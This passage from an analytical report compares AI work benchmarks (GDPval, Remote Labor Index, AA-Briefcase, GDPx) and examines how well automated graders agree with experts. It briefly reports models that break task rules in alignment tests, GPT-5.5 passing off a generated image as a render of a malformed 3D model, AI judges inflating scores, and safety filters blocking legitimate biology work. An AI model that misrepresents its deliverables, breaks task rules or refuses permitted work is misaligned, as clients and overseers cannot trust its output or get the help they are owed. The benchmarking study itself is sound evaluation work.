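However, GLM 5.2 got no feedback between attempts. Patwardhan and colleagues argue that their formula underestimates the time saved, because a professional would correct the request after a bad result and would get quicker at reviewing. Both objections are sound. Which matters more depends on whether the professional can tell what went wrong, since repeating the same request mostly wastes her time.

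Using averages for the whole test also overstates the saving, because models lose more often on long tasks, which take the most time to redo. For example, if one task takes 60 minutes and has a win rate of 60%, and another takes 748 minutes and has a win rate of 18%, their averages are 404 minutes and 39%, the same as GPT-5's. But the expected time for one try is 432 minutes, which is slower than working alone. The formula can also understate the saving, because it assumes that every task goes to the model first, and a professional who knows what the model is good at would be more selective.

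The formula also leaves out the time it takes to write the request and collect the files. GDPval's requests are unusually complete, and GPT-5 did worse when the researchers shortened them. Someone who has to write a page of instructions to get a good memo should add that time to M and R.

The formula also leaves out the cost of catastrophic errors, as Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge. GPT-5 produced a dangerous deliverable about once in 55 tasks, and trying it once saved about $54 per task. If reviewers caught nine in ten of the dangerous deliverables, one would get through about every 550 tasks, after savings of about $30,000. An error that cost more than that would cancel those savings. Leaving out these errors overstates the saving unless people make them just as often, and nobody measured how often GDPval's experts did.

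The weakest input may be H, because the experts only estimated their working times, whereas software recorded how long graders spent on their reviews. Any error in the experts' estimates would skew the calculated saving in the same direction.

The experts may have overestimated how long they worked. The median time for a gold task is 5 hours in the GDPval paper, but 2.34 hours in the separate set of expert times that Zeinali and colleagues used. Halving H to 202 minutes and leaving review at 109 raises the break-even win rate to 56%. GPT-5's users would then have worked at 0.85 times their unaided speed, and even a win rate of 84.9% would make them only 1.4 times as fast. Review might take less time on shorter tasks, which would reduce this effect. Even so, the modest saving is uncertain because it depends on people's recollection of how long they worked.

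### From time to economic value

*Joules-to-GDP* turns GDPval verdicts into dollars. Zeinali and colleagues value each task at the time an expert took multiplied by the median hourly wage in that occupation. They credit a model with the full amount if an automated grader judges its deliverable a win or a tie, and with nothing if it loses, then subtract the cost of running the model. For example, if a task takes an accountant three hours at $40 an hour and the model costs $2 to run, a win is worth $118 and a loss costs $2.

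They then average the results, weighting occupations by sector GDP and employment, and divide by the energy the model used. GLM 5.2 ranked first of five models on value, at $74.19 per task, or $72.27 after running costs. It used about as much energy per task as a laptop uses in four hours of work. Gemma 4 31B, a smaller Google model, delivered 56% of GLM 5.2's net value with 23% of the energy, so it was the better choice for anyone whose main constraint is energy rather than the quality of the work.

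A model can be worth more per task in an occupation where it wins less often. With this weighting, GLM 5.2 won or tied on 96% of the tasks for concierges and recreation workers, but only 69% of those for engineers. Yet the engineering tasks were worth about $205 each after running costs, compared with $54 for the concierge and recreation tasks, because engineers earn more and their tasks took longer. These figures are rough because there were only five tasks per occupation. They also measure the cost of the labour that a model might replace, which can be very different from what the work is worth to a client.

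These values leave out expert review, as Zeinali and colleagues acknowledge. Patwardhan and colleagues put the average review at $86 and 109 minutes. GLM 5.2's average output was worth $74 and saved 1.64 hours, or 98 minutes, so subtracting the review would turn both gains into small losses. The comparison is approximate, since the two papers weight tasks differently and used different expert times, but it means that only someone willing to use the work unchecked would gain the $72.

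The same omission affects repeated runs. Allowing GLM 5.2 four attempts raised the value of its output from $74.19 to $93.42 per task when at least one success earned full credit, but that figure leaves out the work of finding the successful attempt. When Zeinali and colleagues gave credit only if all four attempts succeeded, the value fell to $57.12, which is closer to what a user could count on without checking the attempts.

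Zeinali and colleagues also had a second set of deliverables from experts who used Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Claude Opus 4.7 as they worked. These come closer to measuring time saved directly. They report that the assisted experts took about 23% less time on average, a speed-up of 1.3. The formula, with GPT-5's times and Opus 4.7's GDPval score of 80.3%, would have predicted a speed-up of about 2.1.

The measured time saving is uncertain because its 95% interval runs from 5% more time to 46% less and different people did the assisted and unassisted work. Even a 46% saving would make the work only 1.85 times as fast. GLM 5.2 matched the assisted experts' deliverables only about half as often as it matched those of the unassisted experts, so the assisted experts may have used some of the help to do better work instead of finishing sooner. Measured against the assisted experts, the model's net value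 per unit of energy fell by 70%. The value of handing a task over entirely therefore shrinks as professionals start using AI themselves.

The paper comes with 83 more tasks, called GDPWorks, which the data company Snorkel AI created. They add 36 occupations that GDPval lacks, including environmental scientists and purchasing managers. The tasks are also longer, with a median expert time of 4 hours, and the median task has six reference files, compared with one in GDPval. Each has an assisted and an unassisted deliverable with times for both, so researchers can check whether the saving holds on longer work. Zeinali and colleagues have not done this yet, and all their reported results come from the original 220 tasks.

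## What happens when the work is longer, messier or taken from a real market?

In GDPval, experts write tasks for the test, and a model gets a complete request and the files it needs. Three newer tests make the work less tidy. The Remote Labor Index (RLI) uses projects that freelancers have already completed. AA-Briefcase scatters a task's requirements across a company's emails, chats and spreadsheets. GDPx puts a model in a simulated workplace for up to eight hours. Models that match experts on GDPval do much worse on these tests, for different reasons on each.

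### Finished freelance projects

The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit research group, and the data company Scale AI built the RLI. Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025, *Remote Labor Index*) recruited 358 freelancers on the online marketplace Upwork and bought samples of their past projects for an average of $41 each. They rejected more than half of the samples, added some work that other professionals had published online, and ended up with 240 projects. Each has a brief, the input files and the professional's deliverable.

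The professionals valued the work at $143,991 in total. A project took them 28.9 hours on average, and the median of 11.5 hours was more than twice GDPval's. These hours are self-reported, but they fit well with what the freelancers earned, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* (Brand and Burnham, 2026), a comparison of three such tests written for Epoch AI. One of the longest published projects took 60 hours and required a 3D model of a set of earbuds and five product animations, based on pictures of the earbuds from different angles.

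The projects come from a real market but don't represent all of it. The researchers left out physical work, anything that requires talking to the client or working in a team, and jobs whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine optimisation. They also left out work that evaluators couldn't easily inspect in a web viewer, such as back-end programming. The final set covers 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and leans towards design, video, audio and 3D modelling. Its tasks come from a more realistic source than GDPval's, but they cover a narrower range of work.

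Evaluators compare the model's deliverable with the professional's. The model's passes if it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work. Three people judge each deliverable, and the majority decides. The share of projects that pass is called the automation rate. The researchers tried rubrics first, but a design could meet the listed criteria and still fall short of professional standards. They have kept human judges because an AI judge they tried rated new models' work far too highly.

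In the first round, evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time. Two people who each passed 3% of deliverables at random would also agree about 94% of the time, because both would reject nearly everything. The figure therefore shows that the evaluators rejected most of the work, but not that they could recognise the rare success. As a safeguard, the researchers audited every deliverable marked as successful. The evaluators spent an average of 11.4 minutes on each deliverable, compared with over an hour per comparison in GDPval, so they could have missed a subtle mistake in a data analysis.

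The early failures were usually obvious. About 18% of deliverables had corrupted or unusable files, and 36% were incomplete. One kind of failure was an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The best agent, Manus, completed six projects worth a total of $1,720, or 1.2% of the value of all the projects. It had therefore succeeded mostly on cheaper work.

| Reported | Best model or agent | Automation rate | Projects completed |
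|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% | 6 of 240 |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% | 10 of 240 |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% | 35 of 218 |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% | 99 of 240 |

The July figure covers fewer projects because the US government restricted access to Fable 5 before the evaluation was complete, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. If the model had failed every remaining project, its rate would have been 14.6%. The current version of the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8%, which matches 38 successes out of 240 projects.

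The latest jump is the largest. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* reports a rate of 41.3% for the new model, up from 17.9% for Fable 5.1, which was released two months earlier. The new rate is about twice that of Claude Opus 5.5 (21.3%) and GPT-6 Astra (20.8%).

Better models seem to explain most of the progress since 2025, though a better harness explains some of it. The first agents had one hour per project and little relevant software, according to Brand and Burnham. By July 2026, agents had up to 24 hours, more than 30 professional applications, and a second agent that reviewed drafts as a demanding client would. But Claude Opus 4.5 scored only about 4% even after the researchers extended the time limit and installed more software. In the July round, Fable 5 completed about twice as many projects as Opus 4.8 in a similar setup, although it had a larger budget to cover its higher prices.

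### Requirements buried in a company's files

Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, launched AA-Briefcase in June 2026. It has 91 tasks in four simulated projects, each lasting several weeks, in data science, product management, banking operations and heavy-industry strategy. Artificial Analysis' *Announcing AA-Briefcase* (2026) describes nearly 2,000 source files, including exports with more than 3,500 emails and 25,000 messages from the chat program Slack. Some of the files contradict each other.

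Suppose a manager asks for a board presentation about a delayed product. Two weeks earlier, the finance director asked in a chat for all costs to be in euros, and yesterday an engineer emailed a new launch date. A model that never opens those messages can produce polished slides, but they will have the wrong currency and launch date.

The scoring has three parts so that it can catch work like this. A rubric of pass-or-fail checks covers whether the model followed the instructions, found the hidden requirements, used the right evidence and reached the right conclusions. Two pairwise comparisons with another model's deliverable determine which analysis is more thorough and better supported, and which document looks more professional. Artificial Analysis combines the three parts into one Elo rating.

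At launch, Fable 5 had the highest share of passed checks, but it passed every check on only about three of the 91 tasks (3%). On 31 tasks, no model scored above 50%. The weaker models often missed relevant files or handed in nothing usable, while the stronger ones usually delivered something but more often overlooked a requirement.

Scores have risen since then. In early December 2026, Claude Sonnet 5.5 led the leaderboard on Artificial Analysis' *AA-Briefcase v1.1* with a rating of 1811, followed by Opus 5.5 with 1796 and Fable 5.2 with 1781. Sonnet 5.5's 30-point lead over Fable 5.2 implies a win rate of only 54% against it.

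The models rank differently if only the rubric counts. In Anthropic's results, Fable 5.2 passes 66.1% of the checks and Opus 5.5 passes 61.2%, yet Opus 5.5 has the higher Elo rating. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon passes 61.8%, slightly more than Opus 5.5, but is 189 Elo points behind it. With a gap of that size, Opus 5.5 would be expected to win about three comparisons in four, so analysis and presentation must account for most of the difference. These averages don't show how many tasks a model got entirely right, because a model could pass two-thirds of the checks on every task without fully completing any of them.

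### Eight hours in a simulated workplace

GDPx comes from SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers computer chips and AI. Specialist companies supplied its 206 tasks, which span 11 fields, including chip design, law, finance and quantitative trading. According to Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check*, a model normally has up to eight hours for each task, and its score is its average success rate over three attempts, with every field counting equally. The eight hours are a limit on the model's time, not an estimate of how long a person would need.

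The finance test includes an imaginary deal in which a private equity fund buys about 62% of a snack company for $880 million. The model has to find the facts it needs in about 2,000 files, much as a junior associate would.

When Kan and colleagues released GDPx in November 2026, Opus 5.5 came first with 12.0%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon with 10.9% and GPT-6 Astra with 9.6%. Every model scored zero in law, and only Gemini 4 Carbon scored above zero in finance, according to Tamindir's *En İyi Yapay Zeka Ajanı Yeni Testte Yüzde 12'yi Geçemedi*. These zeros have little effect on the overall score. Without law and finance, Opus 5.5 would have averaged 14.7%.

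Low success rates also make each success expensive. Opus 5.5 cost $51.41 per task and Gemini 4 Carbon $16.29, or very roughly $430 and $150 per success, not counting the cost of checking which attempts had succeeded.

### Why the same models pass one test and fail another

The gap between GDPval and the RLI is too large to be a matter of noisy grading:

| Model | GDPval, wins or ties | RLI automation rate |
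|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 39.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% | 6.3% |

Success on GDPval fell as tasks got longer. But on the RLI, the Center for AI Safety found that models did as well or slightly better on the projects that had taken people longest. Models can write in minutes some code that would take a person hours, but they still can't transcribe music, which a skilled musician does quickly.

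Short tasks can be hard too. APEX-Agents, a test from the company Mercor, covers work in investment banking, consulting and corporate law, and its tasks take experts about two hours on average. Brand and Burnham report that the best score on it in February 2026 was 30%, compared with 74% on GDPval.

Part of that difference comes from how the designers chose their tasks. GDPval's experts wrote tasks that were typical of their jobs, while APEX-Agents used language models to make its tasks harder. Kan and colleagues describe how difficult it is to make tasks that today's models solve less than 20% of the time and that are hard for the right reasons. A score of 12% on such tasks helps to tell the top models apart, but it doesn't measure how much professional work they can do. The RLI's low scores are more informative about that, since clients didn't choose their projects to be hard for AI.

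Finding the relevant information is another difficulty. For each check in AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis worked out the smallest set of files that a model had to read. The strongest group of models passed about 55% of the checks that needed only the prompt and about 40% of those that needed five or more files. The 15-point drop probably overstates the effect of searching, because checks that draw on five files are likely to be harder in other ways. These models also failed about 45% of the checks that needed only the prompt, so searching accounts for only a minority of their failures.

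The RLI's briefs, like GDPval's requests, come with everything the model needs, so missing context can't explain the low scores. The kind of file is a more likely explanation. Office documents make up much of GDPval, while the RLI asks for floor plans, 3D models, animations and music. To do this work well, a model has to operate graphical programs and look at or listen to the result. Mazeika and colleagues found that many failures came from agents that couldn't check their work and fix the mistakes. The agents' few successes included audio editing, logos, written reports and interactive charts, most of which they could produce with code or an image generator.

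Later models have worked around the problem in ways a client would not welcome. For one architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was malformed.

The RLI also limits which software models can use. Its desktop setup runs on Linux, which can't run Photoshop or the design program Fusion 360, so models have to use free alternatives such as GIMP and FreeCAD. The freelancers presumably used whatever software they liked. Some of the RLI's difficulty therefore comes from the test setup and would shrink if models had the same tools as professionals.

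Safety filters, which block or divert requests that look dangerous, also lower some scores in three of GDPx's fields: cybersecurity, biology and alignment (whether a model behaves as intended). Tamindir reports that GPT-6 Astra moves from third place to first when these three are excluded. Kan and colleagues think weaker filters probably explain why Gemini 4 Carbon did best in biology. Refusals are unlikely to account for every low score even in these fields, because models broke at least one of the task's rules in 196 of 200 cybersecurity trials in the alignment tests. Refusals also don't explain the zeros in law and finance, where the filters don't normally apply.

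Whether to count a refusal as a failure depends on what the score is for. A researcher measuring what a model can do should leave refusals out, but one measuring how useful it is should count them, because a biologist whose legitimate request is blocked gets no help, however capable the model is. A filter can also change which model does the work. Anthropic routes many flagged biology and cybersecurity requests from Fable 5.2 to its Opus models, so a score reported for Fable 5.2 may partly reflect the work of an Opus model.

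### One ring, several scores

In one RLI project, a client wanted an engagement ring redesigned with a pointed oval "marquise" stone in place of the rectangular one. The client asked for a 3D model and photorealistic pictures in rose and yellow gold. Fable 5's ring was much better than those from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, but the prongs that held the stone were crudely rounded, and the Center for AI Safety concluded that the work would not be accepted as finished.

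The same ring would get different scores under different grading rules. It would win pairwise comparisons with both other models and score 100%, but it scores zero under the RLI's rule. An imaginary rubric might give one point each for the right stone, a matching band, a 3D file that opens, pictures in both metals, and professional-looking prongs. If the ring met the first four criteria, it would score 80%, or zero if the test required all five.

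A rule that requires a model to pass every check becomes much harder to satisfy as the number of checks grows. If a model passes each check with probability p, and the checks are independent, its chance of passing all n of them is pⁿ. A model that passes 95% of checks would get a perfect score on only 36% of tasks with 20 checks each. Real checks aren't independent, because a model that misreads the request fails several at once, so perfect scores are more common than the formula predicts, though still rare.

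BankerToolBench, a test of junior investment bankers' work from Handshake AI and McGill University, has an average of 150 criteria per task. The Decoder's *500 investment bankers review AI outputs and find none ready* gives results for GPT-5.4 under several standards:

| Standard | GPT-5.4's result |
|---|---|
| Share of criteria met | Just over half |
| Useful as a starting point | 16% of outputs |
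| Useful as a starting point in three consistent runs | 13% |
| Every critical criterion met | 2% of tasks |
| Ready to send to a client | 0% |

The second row may be too strict, since more than half of the bankers said they would use the AI's work as a starting point. The last row is the relevant one for someone who wants to send the work out unread. Other tests have stricter rules for particular errors. In a legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with the legal AI company Harvey, a deliverable that passes every criterion still gets no credit if it contains a material hallucination, meaning an important claim that the source documents don't support. That seems right for legal work, where an invented clause can do more harm than clumsy writing.

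A relative score can also show progress that doesn't appear in a pass rate. In 2025, when nearly all AI deliverables in the RLI were unacceptable, its evaluators compared them in pairs. Manus finished 98 Elo points ahead of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which implies that it would win 64% of their comparisons, although their automation rates were only 2.5% and 0.8%. ChatGPT agent ranked third by Elo but fifth by automation rate.

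Grading work on whether it is acceptable can produce a higher score than comparing its quality with a professional's. Judging by the experts who regraded GPT-5's losses on GDPval, it would have scored about 82% instead of 39% if its work had only needed to be usable. The RLI's standard is higher, because the work must also satisfy the brief as well as the professional's version does. But work can pass the RLI despite a small difference in quality that would count as a loss in GDPval. The scoring rule therefore can't explain why GPT-5 completed only 1.7% of the RLI's projects. Most of that gap must come from the projects themselves and the tools GPT-5 had for doing them.

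## How does an automated grader replace an expert, and how closely do they agree?

Patwardhan and colleagues estimate that each expert review costs $86, so the 1,980 comparisons behind one model's GDPval score cost about $170,000. A developer might pay that for a major release, but not every time its engineers change a prompt or compare two versions of a model in training. Routine testing therefore depends on automated graders. Some compare two deliverables, while others check a single deliverable against a rubric.

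### Comparing two sets of files

OpenAI trained its GDPval grader, based on GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, to compare a model's deliverable with the human one, as the experts do. The grader opens the files in a container, a sealed-off computing environment with software for reading documents, spreadsheets, images and other formats.

The container limits what the grader can judge. It has no internet access and runs only Python, so the grader can't assess a task that involves finding music online or test a program written in another language. The grader also struggles with sounds other than speech. For reasons like these, OpenAI marks 12 of the 220 gold tasks as ungradable, including three for software developers. The container also lacks some fonts, which makes some human deliverables look different than they would on a computer that has them. An expert could lose a comparison over a layout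 that was fine when they submitted it.

Artificial Analysis runs the same 220 tasks in its own test, GDPval-AA, but its judges compare the work of two models instead of comparing a model's work with a person's. According to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, every model works in the same harness, with up to 250 turns per task. Software converts each submission into text and page images, randomly labels the two submissions A and B, and gives them to a judge along with the task and its reference files. Artificial Analysis spreads the first matches evenly across tasks, judges and opponents, then favours pairs of models with similar ratings, because a match between a strong model and a weak one provides little information.

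The page images matter for tasks such as one in Artificial Analysis' *GDPval-AA v2.1 Benchmark*. A technician for a touring band must draw a one-page stage plan showing every microphone, amplifier and monitor speaker. The drummer's speaker must stand diagonally in front of the drum kit, at about ten o'clock. A judge that saw only the text of the PDF could check the labels but not whether the speaker was in the right place.

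In early 2026, a single model judged every comparison, first Gemini 3 Pro and then Gemini 3.1 Pro. Artificial Analysis replaced it in June with a panel of three models from different developers, and updated the panel in September to GPT-5.6 Sol, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5. Each comparison goes to one judge on the panel, so a single verdict is no more reliable than before, but a judge that favours its own model family now affects only about a third of the results. The exception is tasks with audio or video, which all go to Gemini 3.8 Flash.

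Artificial Analysis has also moved the fixed point of its Elo scale, so a model's rating alone no longer shows how it compares with a professional. From June, it set the human experts at 1000, so a model rated 1200 would be expected to beat them in 76% of comparisons. In the autumn, it instead set the model DeepSeek V4.1 Flash at 1600. Claude Opus 5.5 led the table in November with 1866, which implies a win rate of 82% against the DeepSeek model.

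The same update introduced Crowd-BT, a way of fitting ratings that allows for judges' mistakes. Suppose a perfectly reliable judge would prefer A to B with probability p, and a real judge reports the right preference with probability q. In the standard form of the model, the chance that the real judge picks A is

qp + (1 − q)(1 − p)

If p is 90% and q is 80%, the judge picks A only 74% of the time. An ordinary Elo calculation would turn that 74% into a lead of 182 points, but Crowd-BT recovers the 90% and gives a lead of 382. According to Artificial Analysis, the order of the models stays largely the same. But a win rate calculated from the new ratings, such as the 82% for Opus 5.5, estimates how often a reliable judge would pick the model. The actual judges would have picked Opus less often.

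A grader can also score a deliverable on its own. *BRIDGE* (2026), a study of how much time people need for tasks, had Gemini 3 Pro rate GDPval deliverables from 1 to 5 and counted a 4 or 5 as success. The judge never saw the expert's version, so a model could pass every task even if graders comparing the two would always prefer the expert's. The paper describes the result as at best a proxy for expert preferences.

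### Checking one criterion at a time

A rubric lets experts do their part of the grading in advance. HealthBench, an OpenAI test, has 5,000 health conversations and 48,562 criteria written by physicians. An automated grader, GPT-4.1, reads a model's reply and decides whether it meets each criterion. Testers can reuse the physicians' criteria to grade any number of models.

Akyürek, Gosai and colleagues (2025) applied this approach to law and finance in *PRBench*. They recruited 182 professionals, who wrote 1,100 tasks based on their own questions and those of clients. Each task has 10 to 30 criteria, weighted from −10 to 10. Positive weights are for content the answer should include, and negative weights are for content it shouldn't, such as a discussion of an irrelevant section of the US tax code. The score for a task is the points earned divided by the sum of the positive weights.

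For example, a rubric might give 10 points for the correct tax treatment, 6 for mentioning a filing deadline and 2 for a plain summary, and subtract 5 for discussing the irrelevant section. An answer that misses only the deadline but also discusses that section scores 10 + 2 − 5 = 7 out of 18, or 39%.

A criterion has to make sense by itself. *ProfBench* (Wang, Jung and colleagues, 2025) shows the judge only the answer and one criterion, and asks for a yes or no. It leaves out the original request because that might confuse the judge. One task asks for an investment memo on a fund that raises money for vaccination, and one criterion is that the memo says breaching the fund's liquidity policy could hurt its credit rating. A judge can look for that statement without knowing much about finance.

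ProfBench has 80 such tasks in physics, chemistry, finance and consulting. Each took an expert 10 to 20 hours, including writing the criteria and marking three models' answers, and reviewers sent back 41% of the criteria for improvement. For the automated grading, Wang and colleagues chose GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, which produced roughly 3,500 verdicts for $0.70. Gemini 2.5 Pro performed equally well on their combined measure of accuracy and fairness, but cost $41.46.

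A judge that checks only for listed points can miss invented claims. In AA-Briefcase, Artificial Analysis shows the rubric judge the task, the criterion and the submission, but not the company files the submission cites, so the judge can check that a citation is present and specific, but not that the source supports the claim. The legal benchmark that Artificial Analysis runs with Harvey adds a separate check, in which one judge compares the deliverable with the case documents and lists possible false statements. A second judge then re-examines each statement and can dismiss it from the list.

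### What 66% agreement means

To test its GDPval grader, OpenAI compared the grader's verdicts with those of experts who had judged the same work. Let H be the expert's verdict and A the grader's, where 1 means the model's deliverable was better, 0 means the human's was better and 0.5 is a tie. Agreement is the average of

1 − |H − A|

Agreement is scored as 1 when two verdicts match, 0 when they are opposite, and 0.5 when one is a tie and the other is a win or loss. On this measure, the grader's agreement with experts was 65.7%, and agreement between two experts was 70.8%. Patwardhan and colleagues excluded the 12 ungradable tasks and any case in which the grader failed to return a valid score.

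The gap of five percentage points is less reassuring than it looks, because a grader can score quite well on this measure without reading anything. Flipping a coin would give 50% on average. Always answering "tie" would give at least 50%, since it earns half marks when the expert picks a winner and full marks when the expert also calls a tie. OpenAI's results for GPT-5.2 imply that 21% of its comparisons were ties, so always answering "tie" on that set would score about 61%.

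The experts' agreement is 20.8 points above the 50% floor, and the grader's is 15.7 points above it, or about three quarters as much.

OpenAI's automated grader agreed with experts 65.7% of the time, which is weak evidence of good judgment. A grader that always preferred the human deliverable would agree with experts about 87% of the time on GPT-4o, which won only 12.5% of its comparisons (ignoring ties). Across GPT-4o, o4-mini, o3, GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1, whose win rates average 32.7%, the same grader would score about 67%. The comparison is rough, since the 65.7% also covers Gemini and Grok and leaves out some tasks. A grader that always picked the human would be useless, because it would give every model a win rate of zero, but its agreement rate is barely distinguishable from that of a grader that reads the files.

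Cohen's kappa is a common way to correct for this. If p_o is the observed agreement and p_e is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each grader uses each verdict, then

κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

Perfect agreement gives 1. A grader that always gives the same answer gets 0, however often it happens to be right.

Correcting for chance agreement can lower the figure a lot. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026), a study of AI-written clinical notes, two generations of a model graded how serious various facts were. They agreed 66% of the time, almost the same figure as for OpenAI's grader, but kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.18. Two graders from different model families reached a kappa of 0.66 when they used a written rubric.

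Patwardhan and colleagues considered kappa less applicable because their verdicts are ordered, with a tie between a win and a loss, but a weighted version of kappa exists for ordered verdicts. *One note in three* (2026), a related study of AI medical scribes, used it on 20 facts that a physician and a pair of AI graders had both rated for severity. The physician and the AI pair gave the same grade 70% of the time. Giving half credit for adjacent grades, as GDPval's measure does, raised the figure to 85%, while weighted kappa was 0.63. A weighted kappa for GDPval would make its grader much easier to assess.

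### Agreement on rubrics

Reported agreement with experts is higher for graders that use rubrics. *Professional Reasoning Benchmark*, Scale AI's web page for PRBench, reports that OpenAI's o4-mini, the benchmark's judge, agreed with experts on 80.2% of verdicts, while two experts agreed with each other on 79.6%. These figures are not directly comparable with GDPval's, because a rubric judge answers a much narrower question. It is easier to agree on whether a memo mentions a deadline than on whether it is better than another memo.

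PRBench gives two other measures, based on answers by GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 to 101 tasks. One is macro-F1, which combines accuracy on the criteria an answer meets with accuracy on those it doesn't, so a judge can't score well by marking every criterion as met.

| Pair | Raw agreement | Kappa | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini and an expert | 80.2% | 0.603 | 0.801 |
| Two experts | 79.6% | 0.589 | 0.813 |

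The judge scores higher on two measures and the experts on the third. The experts' figures aren't quite consistent, since macro-F1, as usually calculated, can't exceed raw agreement on the same verdicts, so they probably come from different calculations. The differences between the judge and the experts are tiny in any case, so it seems fair to call them equal.

ProfBench's best judge, Gemini 2.5 Pro, has almost the same macro-F1, 0.792. But ProfBench's experts agreed with one another far more closely than PRBench's did, with a kappa of 0.912 (a version for more than two graders) on a sample of 1,127 verdicts. A judge with a macro-F1 of about 0.8 therefore agrees with experts about as well as another expert does on PRBench, but much less well on ProfBench. A grader's agreement with people is hard to interpret without knowing how well people agree on the same material.

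The judge's mistakes matter less when testers only need an average, because wrong passes and wrong fails can cancel out. If an answer meets 60 of 100 criteria, and a judge wrongly fails ten of those and wrongly passes ten others, the judge is right on only 80 criteria but still gives the correct total of 60. Something like this happened on ProfBench, where the chosen judge's overall scores for three models were within 0.7 to 1.3 percentage points of the experts' scores. This doesn't help a user who wants to know which parts of a particular memo are wrong.

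Splitting a judgment into yes-or-no questions seems to help automated graders agree with experts. *RubricsTree* (2026), a study of AI health assistants, compared its detailed criteria with a grader that applied general principles to the whole answer. Agreement with a panel of experts, measured by kappa, was 0.787 with the detailed criteria and 0.431 with the general principles.

But agreement on the criteria doesn't establish that they are the right ones. Akyürek and colleagues had independent experts review the finished PRBench rubrics, and the experts accepted 93.9% of the criteria. They marked each criterion as valid or not, which works well for finding bad criteria but is unlikely to reveal missing ones. The Remote Labor Index gave up on rubrics for a similar reason.

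### When experts disagree

Developers usually want an automated grader to agree with an expert as often as two experts agree with each other. A grader can exceed that rate, because two experts who both make occasional mistakes will disagree with each other more often than either would with someone who was always right.

A simple model shows how much room there is. Suppose every GDPval comparison has a right answer, there are no ties, and each expert gets it right with probability q, independently of the others. Two experts agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

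q² + (1 − q)² = 0.708

which gives a q of about 82%. A perfect grader would therefore agree with an individual expert 82% of the time, well above 70.8%. OpenAI's grader, with 65.7% agreement, would be right about 74% of the time. If three experts voted, the majority would be right about 92% of the time.

On these assumptions, an automated grader that matches human agreement is as good as one expert who gets nearly one comparison in five wrong. GDPval's human scores come from three experts per output, so it is fairer to compare the grader with all three experts together.

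*An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) used a standard like this. It compared each of three physicians with the combined verdict of the other two, and a fourth physician settled any disagreements. Average kappa was 0.81. Agreement was lower on whether an answer had applied the evidence properly, where physicians' kappas ranged from 0.48 to 0.69. The automated grader's kappas were higher there, but the paper warns against treating this as an advantage, because the criteria were ambiguous and few answers met some of them.

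In a small test in *The Alien Space of Science* (2026), a GPT-5.5 judge agreed with individual experts more often than the experts agreed with one another. The judge's verdict matched 68% of fifty expert judgments on ten pairs of AI-written research reports, while two experts agreed with each other 58% of the time. The judge also matched the majority of five experts on eight of the ten pairs. Ten pairs are too few to show that the judge is better than an expert.

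The model's weakest assumption is that a right answer always exists. Two marketing managers may prefer different slide decks because their clients have different tastes, without either being wrong. Adding more experts would then give a better estimate of how opinion divides, and a grader that always picked the majority's choice would hide that division. For work like this, the share of experts who prefer each version would be more useful than the majority's choice.

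An automated grader that agrees with experts on one kind of work may not agree with them on another. *BenGER* (2026), a test of German legal reasoning, found that its automated judge's average grade was almost identical to that of human reviewers. The reviewers' highest and lowest grades for the same answer differed by an average of 23.9 points. In a further test of whether a judge could replace a single expert, GPT-5.4-mini passed on answers written by people but failed on answers written by AI models. The correlation between human and automated grades for whether the result was correct was also lower for AI-written answers, at 0.62 compared with 0.76 for human-written ones. The group of reviewers was too small for these results to be conclusive, but developers who want to grade AI-written work should check their graders on that kind of work.

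## Where do automated graders go wrong?

In mid-2026 the Center for AI Safety tested whether an AI judge could replace the human evaluators of the Remote Labor Index. The judge was an agent that opened the model's finished work and the professional's in real applications, inspected both, and decided whether a client would accept the model's. The researchers set the judge's pass mark using four earlier models and agents, then ran it on two newer models.

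| Models | Human pass rate | AI judge's pass rate |
|---|---|---|
| Four earlier models and agents | 3.3% | about 3% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.25% | 17.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.33% | 18.8% |

The judge ranked the models almost correctly, with a rank correlation of 0.90, where 1 would be a perfect match. But its score was 2.9 times too high for GPT-5.5 and 2.3 times too high for Opus 4.8. It also got the gaps between models wrong. Human evaluators put Opus 4.8 five points above the earlier group and two points above GPT-5.5, while the judge put it nearly 16 points above the earlier group and one point above GPT-5.5.

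### How false passes inflate a score

When almost all the work fails, a judge has many chances to pass a failure and few to reject a success. If a model's true success rate is s, and the judge passes a share t of its successes and a share f of its failures, the judge reports a success rate of

s × t + (1 − s) × f

Suppose a model succeeds on 6.3% of tasks, and the automated grader passes every success but also 12% of failures. The measured success rate would be 6.3% + (93.7% × 0.12), or about 17.5%, and nearly two-thirds of the passed work would be unacceptable. With the same grader, a model that failed every task would score 12%.

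Such a judge can rank models well and still be wrong about how much work they can do. Two models with true success rates of 5% and 10% would score 16.4% and 20.8%. The order is right, but the second model looks about a quarter better than the first when it is twice as good.

In the Center's results, however, the judge's false-pass rate must have been higher for the newer model, GPT-5.5, than for the earlier group. The judge passed only about 3% of the earlier group's work, so it can't have passed much more than 3% of that group's failures. It must have passed at least 12% of GPT-5.5's failures, which is about four times that rate or more.

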